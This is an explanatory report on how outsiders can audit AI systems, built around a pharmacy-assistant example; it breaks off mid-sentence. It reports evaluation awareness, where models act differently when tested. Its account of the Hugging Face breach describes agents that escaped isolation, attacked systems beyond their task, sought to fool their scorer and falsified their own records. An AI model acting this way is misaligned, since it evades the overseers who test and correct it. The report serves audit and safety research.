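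Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff at OpenAI who tried a model built for long-running tasks saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from what it had learned.

### Independent tests of an unchanging system

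Ten thousand questions may provide much less information than 10,000 independent tests. Suppose the pharmacy writes 100 questions and has a program reword each one 100 times. If all the versions of a question tend to succeed or fail together, the pharmacy has in effect run about 100 tests, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.03%. In practice the rewordings probably add some information. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that an innocent change of wording can alter the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

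They also sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When each model always chose its highest-scoring token, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they switched on the random draw and sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A single harmless answer is therefore weak evidence that a particular question is safe. It still counts as one test towards the average over all questions, provided the pharmacy draws the question at random and runs the model with its live settings.

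Repeating the whole test until an assistant passes also invalidates the limit. An assistant that gives one dangerous answer in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If the pharmacy makes 20 versions with the same rate of dangerous answers and tests each one, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

The system must also stay the same after the test. When the pharmacy repairs a fault or changes the model's instructions, it has a new system, and the count of clean tests starts again from zero. Failure rates can change even when the model doesn't. In Williams and colleagues' data, the typical rate varied more during one model's time in service than between models. Changes in the instructions explain some of this variation, so it isn't clear from the data how much was due to users.

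### When somebody is looking for failures

A random sample measures how often ordinary customers run into a failure. Suppose one odd wording reliably produces dangerous advice, and only one question in 100 million uses it. A random test of 10,000 questions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. But if somebody posts the wording online, it could be common by the next day.

Developers therefore also search for failures directly by red-teaming (adversarial testing). One dangerous answer proves that a failure exists, and the developer can study and fix it. An unsuccessful search proves much less. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can miss failures by looking in the wrong place or by settling on an attack that is not the best one. It can also find failures so rare that no user would encounter them.

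The success rate of a search also doesn't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use, because the searcher deliberately chose unusual inputs. Williams and colleagues compared their method, which replays ordinary conversations, with tests built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half, replaying conversations predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, while the tests predicted it 54% of the time, little better than chance. OpenAI still uses both, because a replay of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million.

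### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some researchers try to estimate how likely rare failures are without waiting for one to happen. A model that gives a harmless answer to a question may still have some chance of giving a harmful one. Jones and colleagues estimate that chance for each of several hundred questions, then look at how the highest estimates grow as the set of questions gets larger.

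Each question's chance of drawing a harmful answer can be written as 10⁻ᵏ. Jones and colleagues found that for the riskiest questions, *k* shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest question in 100 has a chance of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴, *k* has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, *k* will be about 2.7 for 10,000 questions and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 questions would then draw a harmful answer nearly 2% of the time, although nobody saw one during the test.

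They tried this on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. Using 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across their tests of this kind, about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction. If a forecast of 30 dangerous answers a month is off by up to a factor of ten, the true number could be anywhere from 3 to 300. The method also assumes that future questions will be like the tested ones and that nobody will adapt their attacks to the model.

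Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a rare harmful answer by using importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives the answer more often, then correct for the change. Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001, and the altered copy gives it with probability 0.2. In 500 attempts, the copy gives the answer about 100 times. Each occurrence counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a failure, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, the correct rate. In their experiments, this took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting. The method requires access to the model's internals, and each estimate applies to one exact question.

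*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behavior in stages, using only a model's inputs and outputs. If one prompt in ten produces an answer over 1,000 tokens long, and one in ten of those produces an answer over 4,000, the longer answers have a probability of 1 in 100. At each stage, the program keeps the prompts with the most extreme results and makes variations of them. It could estimate the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 queries. But the program builds its prompts from random numbers, so they don't resemble customers' questions. Eshra and colleagues present the results as a way to compare models under controlled conditions and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

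### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods rely on the model behaving the same way in a test as it does with a customer. That may not hold if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown signs of evaluation awareness in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, and had told its testers so.

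Newer models can tell most conventional tests from real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. It identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests, and wrongly labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The tests were often recognisable by their format, for example when a question looked like part of an exam. Replayed conversations were much harder to distinguish from live ones.

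Whether a model recognises a test matters only if this changes its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes experiments in which models misbehaved covertly more often when researchers reduced the models' awareness of the test, and less often when researchers increased it. In such cases, test results make a model look safer than it is.

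In August 2026, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues of whether models also respond to who is talking to them. The researchers gave Claude the same tasks while changing only the apparent user. They used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary members of the public. In the four tasks, each with about 100 items, Claude had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, or respond to a request that might be harmful.

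The average effects were small. Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident with well-known AI figures than with the general public that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problem. It also gave them grades 0.11 points lower out of 10. Some individuals had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5 points less confident that it would act as it had said and 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. In a smaller comparison of 24 models from six families, her name lowered confidence that the model would act as it had said in 22, and the fall was statistically significant in 16.

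Older models often revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of cases and GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, in 64%. Among newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash still did so in 63% of cases, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, although their behaviour still changed. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore becoming a less dependable way to catch the effect. Zhong and colleagues found nothing clearly harmful, and their early trials showed no effect on some tasks with more objective answers. The most relevant result for the pharmacy may be that Claude reasoned more often before answering well-known AI figures. If it also takes more care with somebody who looks like an auditor, the test will understate how often it misleads customers.

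Developers describe the same problem in their own safety reports, known as system cards. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activations largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. The increase in mentions seems to conflict with Zhong and colleagues' results, but Zhong's team used different tasks and saw only summaries of this model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account. It also reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information.

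Auditors disagree about whether to rely on sampling real interactions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen", as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). His objection is strongest for new abilities and for harms that must not happen even once. It is weaker for dosing advice, where customers keep asking similar questions and the pharmacy mainly needs to know a rate. The pharmacy can also replay old conversations through a new model, which provides much of what Chiodo wants before any customer is at risk.

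### What the pharmacy can claim about property B

A reasonable test of property B, that no answer contains dangerous dosing advice, would start with 10,000 questions drawn at random from recent customer conversations. The new version would answer each question once, with its usual instructions and filters and the customer's earlier messages. The two pharmacists would judge the answers without knowing which version wrote them. After release, they would judge a new random sample every month and compare the result with the forecast. The pharmacy would also run adversarial tests and report the results as a list of faults and repairs, not as a rate.

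If all 10,000 answers were harmless in the judgement of two pharmacists, the pharmacy could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.03% of answers to questions like these are dangerous. The limit would be higher for a smaller group of questions. If 2% of the questions concern children, the sample contains only 200 such questions, and the limit for them is 3/200, or 1.5%. Lowering it to 0.03% would take 10,000 questions about children alone. Until the pharmacy has checked that many, it would do better to send questions about children to a pharmacist.

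## How much must an auditor be able to see?

An outside auditor could repeat the pharmacy's test of 10,000 dosing questions through its public website, without seeing the model, its instructions or the filters around it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more access than this.

An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, so they can easily miss failures that depend on an odd phrase. The auditor also cannot take the system apart, so when the assistant declines to give a dangerous dose, they cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter caught its answer. A company that knows the test questions can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

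An auditor with the weights has more tools. They can compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input would change the model's output. An attack program can use gradients to find inputs that produce a harmful answer more efficiently than by guessing. The auditor can also study the activations, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to look for harmful abilities that it doesn't normally display. Documents and data help with other questions. For example, the training data could show whether the model had already seen the test questions.

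Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least black-box access. It provides evidence about the actual system, works for any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They also say that the results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice, but that claim is harder to maintain now that newer models can often recognise a test. They leave open when an auditor needs more access.

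### Why companies refuse

In 2021, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google told it that some other check, such as testing inputs and outputs, would always be better than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Companies' other worries are better founded. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that even grey-box access can leak secrets, because someone who sees a model's token probabilities may be able to work out its size and details of its architecture. Tests for dangerous abilities often need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and a dishonest evaluator could use that version to plan a cyberattack. Even an honest evaluator who works for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising visitors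 also takes staff time.

Some of these risks have known remedies. An interface can let auditors run any procedure on a model, including gradient attacks, without letting them copy its weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. Companies can also use confidentiality agreements, expiring accounts and on-site reading rooms, as other industries do. These measures should work well against copying but do less about what auditors remember, which a company can control only through contracts and by choosing auditors carefully.

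For now, developers decide how much outsiders see. Brundage and colleagues report that outsiders often get only black-box access, and that access to model internals, training data and internal test results is highly limited. Time is also short. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. A rushed evaluator may miss a dangerous ability, or report one that isn't there because of an undetected bug in the test. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat time as part of access, alongside the model and information about it. They suggest their highest proposed level, which combines white-box access with comprehensive information, for models whose abilities have jumped sharply or whose release depends on the results.

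### What does deeper access buy?

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment that supports the case for deeper access. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an "auditing game" in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but the team that could only send the model text and read its replies did not.

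The successful team had two advantages at once, so the result doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. It also doesn't show whether the other team would have succeeded with more queries or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues designed a framework to answer questions of this kind. They vary three resources together:

- Access is how much of the model the auditor can see, from its final output through its scores or probabilities to the activations in its hidden layers (the layers between input and output).
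- Data is the number of queries the auditor can make.
- Compute is the size of the auditor's own analysis tool.

The tool is a "probe", a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can see and predicts what the auditor wants to know. The procedure works like this:

1. The researchers choose an audit question and collect cases in which they already know the answer.
2. For one combination of access, data and compute, they train a probe on some of the cases and score it on others.
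3. They repeat this for every combination, and try different probe designs to find the best score each combination allows.
4. They draw curves that connect combinations with equal scores.

If 2,000 queries without access to the model's internals scored the same as 200 queries with it, an auditor who was refused access could ask for 1,800 more queries instead. If no number of queries reached the same score, extra queries could not fully make up for the missing access. The scores are lower limits on what an auditor could achieve, because somebody might invent a better probe.

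Goyal and colleagues applied the framework to three tasks:

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How large is the gap between two groups in the model's average prediction? | Does the response that the developer handed over belong to this query? | Did the model lie in its reply? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
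| Data | 4–100 queries per estimate | 1–1,400 queries per model | 100–3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size in parameters | 500–200,000 | 500–100,000 | 1,200–30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

The researchers trained their own classifiers on synthetic data. Each classifier takes five numbers as input and has three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, so the results of the first two tasks may not carry over to commercial language models. The researchers ran the experiment 64 times for each combination of resources, with different random choices each time.

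### When more data is worth more than access

For fairness, deeper access reduced the average error in the estimated gap by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. With 100 queries and a large probe, the model's outputs alone gave quite accurate estimates.

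This is what one would expect, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The main difficulty is sampling error. Suppose a classifier says yes about half the time. With 50 queries about each group, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.1,

or ten percentage points. With 5,000 queries about each group, it is one point.

The pharmacy's property B, that no answer contains dangerous dosing advice, is similar. The rate of dangerous advice is an average over the assistant's answers, so an auditor estimating it will usually learn more from 10,000 extra answers than from access to the weights.

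### When more data is no substitute

In the manipulation task, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to notice by choosing a similar input for which the model gave the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

The measure of success is the chance that the probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the probe could see only the model's yes-or-no prediction, it scored about 0.5 however much data or compute it had, because a bare "yes" contains no trace of the input that produced it. Averaged over all the data and compute budgets, seeing the model's raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer a further 0.05. The middle layer added almost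 nothing. These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, although that average includes probes with very little data or compute. More data helped little beyond about 100 queries per model.

The cheating developer in this experiment handed over genuine activations from the wrong input. A more determined developer might invent activations to match the query. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing an output, but they didn't test it in this experiment.

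The pharmacy's auditor would face a version of this problem if the company recognised the auditor's account and sent it answers that a pharmacist had checked. A million more questions from the same account wouldn't expose this. The auditor would need to see inside the system, or ask questions from accounts that look like they belong to ordinary customers.

### Catching a model in a lie

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used conversations from Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies. A user asks whether a statement is true, and separate instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

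Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 raised the score of a probe without access to the model's hidden layers by about 0.17, to 0.90. A probe with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts, and 0.98 with 3,000. Access to each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. A company that objects to opening its whole model might therefore offer an auditor access to one layer with little reduction in the score.

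However, results differed among the four language models. The score from the reply's text alone was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral. Mistral was also an exception to the general pattern, because deeper layers continued to help and more data could replace hidden layers. So an access rule that suits one model may be too strict or too lax for another.

All these scores are for the type of lie the probes were trained on. On new types, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. In one new type, the model denied knowing something after the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, the model chose a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, and the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Scores on this second type were highest when the probe saw only the text and a summary of the word probabilities, and fell modestly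 when it also saw hidden layers. With hidden layers, training on more than about 560 transcripts also tended to reduce scores on new types of lie.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned details specific to their training examples, perhaps including traces of the instruction to lie. A probe given more information can pick up more of these details. This is a serious problem for real audits, because an auditor looking for an unknown form of deception has no labelled examples of it.

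The experiments show that "more access" is a poor requirement on its own, because the value of access depends on the question and on the auditor's other resources. They don't refute Casper and colleagues, since they stop at activations and leave out the tools that Casper and colleagues consider most valuable, which are gradient attacks, fine-tuning, training data and company documents.

### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

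In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour at its offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

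The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question. It also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since May and went on to compromise some of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

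The investigators had six days on site, spread over three visits. They could interview staff and request data, but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They read transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, that included the agents' raw reasoning. They couldn't use the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun the model with one condition changed to find out what had caused its behaviour.

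OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish 30. They paraphrased others, and state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise in the report.

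### How later data changed the findings

OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days. It invited the researchers back twice after they reported gaps in their data.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 280 | Nothing with confidence, because they didn't know how complete the data were |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The main types of message and some of the agents' reasoning, but not how sophisticated the cooperation was |
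| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The course of the agents' joint projects, and the fact that agents had falsified some records |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion. Its later analysis suggested that these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. When the investigators first asked for a broader set, OpenAI said it would take substantial additional time to assemble. The investigators offered to continue with what they had, as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, and eventually provided the larger set.

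The first set had misled them on small points as well as large ones. They had thought "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage of some joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually a leading organiser's. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing afterwards that their understanding of the overall events and of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly" during that visit.

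The investigators could measure what was missing from the transcripts because OpenAI separately supplied a copy of the messages the agents had exchanged through a shared service. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 of these messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for the author of each. For the final set, the search found the exact action that sent each of 93 messages, a likely author for six more, and no identifiable author for the remaining one.

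With one miss in 100, the 95% upper limit on the share of messages from missing agents is about 4.7%. The sample therefore supports a claim that the transcripts included the agents behind at least 95% of the messages. Some transcripts had gaps or ended early, so the investigators estimated that they could read a little over 90% of the activity.

The pharmacy's auditor could use the same method. Suppose the company provides a set of order logs and says it is complete. The auditor draws 100 parcels at random from the dispensary's shipping records and looks for each one in the logs. If the company has forgotten that telephone orders bypass the order software, some parcels will probably have no matching entry. The auditor doesn't need access to the model for this check, but does need a record that the people who compiled the logs didn't select.

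### What the investigators established

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few held back from particular steps on ethical grounds, but this rarely limited what they did. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

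The most surprising finding by Wijk and colleagues was that most of the agents wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published the same day, says instead that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material and solutions relevant to their test tasks. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or other agents' records was the main motive for about 30%. These percentages are rough because an AI model classified the motives and the investigators had no time to examine its work closely. Without the agents' raw reasoning, the investigators could hardly have separated the two motives.

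The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy, because some agents had tampered with the records of their own actions. The investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every case they saw was a small and obvious experiment. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but could not rule it out. Their earlier search for deception had missed the tampering. They came across examples while following up that search on their third visit, then ran a dedicated search that found many more.

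### When an AI model reads the evidence

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were also difficult to check. Jackson and Ford report that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

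The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, because it had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident it was analysing. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but say that they can't rule out deliberate deception and might not have detected it. Using another company's model would have removed this conflict, but not the ordinary errors. OpenAI would also have had to let its confidential transcripts leave its control or run the other model on its own premises.

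OpenAI gave the investigators plenty of computing power, raising their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. But this could not replace the transcripts they lacked in the first two visits, and it did little to replace people who could check the results. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, "compute" means a larger probe that learns from known answers, which nobody had for most of the questions about the breach.

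### What remained out of view

The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the extent of the damage, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence. The outside report is therefore mostly about the agents, with very little about the company.

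OpenAI's report covers some of this, including facts that embarrass the company. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to the test, but those on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. OpenAI did not link its agents to the breach until 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. It acknowledges in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI says it brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

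Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Some of those claims are reassuring. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also reports that, in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software used in its coding product greatly reduced agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task.

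Critics object mainly to OpenAI's control over the investigation. Jackson and Ford credit the company with inviting respected researchers, but complain that it "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Cotra agrees that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies volunteering access. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt given to the agents, and that the company didn't respond to a request for comment about the omission. The outside report describes the instructions only in general terms.

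The investigators were more positive and called the exercise an excellent precedent. They also disclosed that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. The separate problem of who should choose and pay investigators was connected here to what they could see, because the company that granted the access could withhold it next time.

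OpenAI's report appeared the day before Jackson and Ford's article, so it doesn't answer them directly. It describes the outside work as a third-party assessment that informed OpenAI's own analysis, and says the company is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour is its conduct during the investigation. It twice responded to complaints about incomplete data by inviting the researchers back, and finally gave them enough to measure the gaps.

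Some of the remaining claims would be fairly easy to check with the right access. An outside team could test OpenAI's claims about its new monitoring system by running the stored transcripts through it in order and recording when the first alert appeared. The team would need the monitor, the transcripts with their original times, and the rules for which alerts wake somebody up, but not the weights of the model that carried out the attack.

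## How can outsiders know that an audit result is genuine and applies to the system in use?

The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach read OpenAI's transcripts themselves, but everyone else has to trust their account. The pharmacy's customers are in the same position if an auditor reports that the assistant answered 10,000 dosing questions without giving dangerous advice. The result may not be genuine, for example because somebody at the company removed the bad answers before the auditor counted them. Or the result may be genuine, but the pharmacy may have since moved its customers to a cheaper model.

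Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that outsiders currently can't confirm that a laboratory tested the system they are using, or that its transcript of the test is complete. A name such as "Model 4.5" doesn't help, because the company can change the model behind it overnight. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, whose makers normally publish a hash of each component. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

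### Do services swap models?

The best evidence of model swapping comes from unofficial resellers, which offer models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the developers don't sell them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such resellers, whose services appear in 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three resellers by fingerprinting, in which a program sends the service a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 tests, the closest match was not the advertised model, and in three more the service matched the advertised model only poorly. At two resellers, the supposed GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

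When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed swaps 5% of the time. Errors that rare can't explain 11 mismatches, but some are odd. One reseller's GPT-5-mini looked like the larger GPT-5, and someone trying to save money would be unlikely to substitute a larger model. The medical results are also hard to interpret. On questions from an American medical licensing exam, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8%, while three resellers' versions scored about 37%, even though all three had matched Gemini 2.5 Flash in the fingerprint test. Either the test missed three swaps, or something else in the resellers' software spoiled the answers. The study used the developers' own services as its standard of comparison, so it provides no evidence against those services.

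A provider can also make a swap much harder to notice. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several methods of detecting hidden swaps. One way to hide a swap is to use a quantised version of the same model, which stores the weights with fewer digits and so costs less to run. Classifiers trained on 10,000 answers from each version did no better than chance at identifying which version had written a new answer. Another way is to swap only some of the time. A statistical test that could recognise a quantised 70-billion-parameter model failed when the provider used that version for only a fifth of requests.

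Newer tests are better and cost little. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly asks a service to pick a letter, number or colour from a list. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices helps to identify the model. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents, and it usually detected a complete swap among 16 models. But changed instructions or settings can cause a false alarm. Partial swaps are still difficult to detect. In simulations for *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), accuracy tests caught two weak substitutes that supplied only a quarter of the answers, but a more closely related model could supply a substantial share and still pass.

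All of these tests assume that the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognise likely test questions, send them to the advertised model, and use a cheaper one for everyone else. Fairness researchers use the term fairwashing for a related deception, in which a company makes an unfair system look fair, for instance by answering an auditor's queries with a different model. In Goyal, Cen and Ho's manipulation experiment, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions could not detect such a switch. A provider could also train the cheaper model to pass the tests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to fool fingerprint audits.

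### Committing to one system

To rule out both a false score and a later swap, the pharmacy has to tie the test and its everyday answers to the same files:

1. Before the test, the pharmacy publishes a commitment, which is a hash of the model's weights, instructions, filters and settings.
2. The auditor then chooses the questions, so nobody can adjust the model to suit them, and publishes a hash of the questions too.
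3. The two parties run the agreed test and publish evidence that the committed system produced the score.
4. Each later answer comes with evidence that the same committed system wrote it.

A common type of hash turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so the pharmacy can't swap a file for a different one after committing to it. The hash also keeps the weights secret, because nobody could guess billions of numbers. Someone could guess a short file, such as the assistant's instructions, then hash the guess and compare the result, so the pharmacy should add a long random number to a short file before hashing it.

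The commitment alone proves little, because the pharmacy could publish the hash of a reliable model and run a less reliable one. The third and fourth steps need evidence that the computation used the model with the published hash. An auditor can get this evidence by repeating some of the computation, relying on special hardware, or checking a mathematical proof.

### Re-running a sample of answers

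So that an auditor can re-run the model, the pharmacy records each conversation with its settings and its seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. At the end of every day, it publishes a hash of these records, because it has to commit to them before it learns which answers the auditor will pick. The auditor, who has a copy of the committed files, then picks some answers at random and runs the model again. If 1% of the month's answers came from another model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with 95% probability. Customers also need to be able to compare the answers they received with the records, or the pharmacy could record better answers than it gave.

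An honest re-run often produces different text. Computers round after every addition, so the way the numbers are grouped affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It calculates (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time, but it calculates 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up. A graphics processor divides each long sum among many small units, and the grouping depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the processor is handling.

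The resulting differences are tiny, and most have no effect. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and that changes the text on which all later tokens depend. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same two open models, with the random draw switched off. The services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies.

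An auditor can allow for rounding by comparing the model's internal values or token probabilities and accepting small differences. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that this works well if the auditor has the weights, the full context and the seed. But a dishonest provider could exploit the allowance by having the model skip words that receive very little of its attention, which changes the output no more than ordinary rounding does. Song estimated that, on the small model Qwen3-4B, a provider that somehow knew in advance which words to skip could save 12–15% of the computation for texts of about 4,000 tokens and 34–55% for texts of 16,000–32,000 tokens.

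Alternatively, the provider can fix the order of every addition, so that the same input always gives the same output. The auditor can then demand an exact match. Either way, the auditor needs the weights. These are public if the pharmacy uses an open model, but a developer with a secret model would have to trust the auditor with them.

### Attestable Audits: running the test in sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that keeps its contents secret even from the computer's owner. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that particular code ran on particular data. The chip signs with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key.

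Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves for both the test and the later answers. At the pharmacy, their protocol would work like this:

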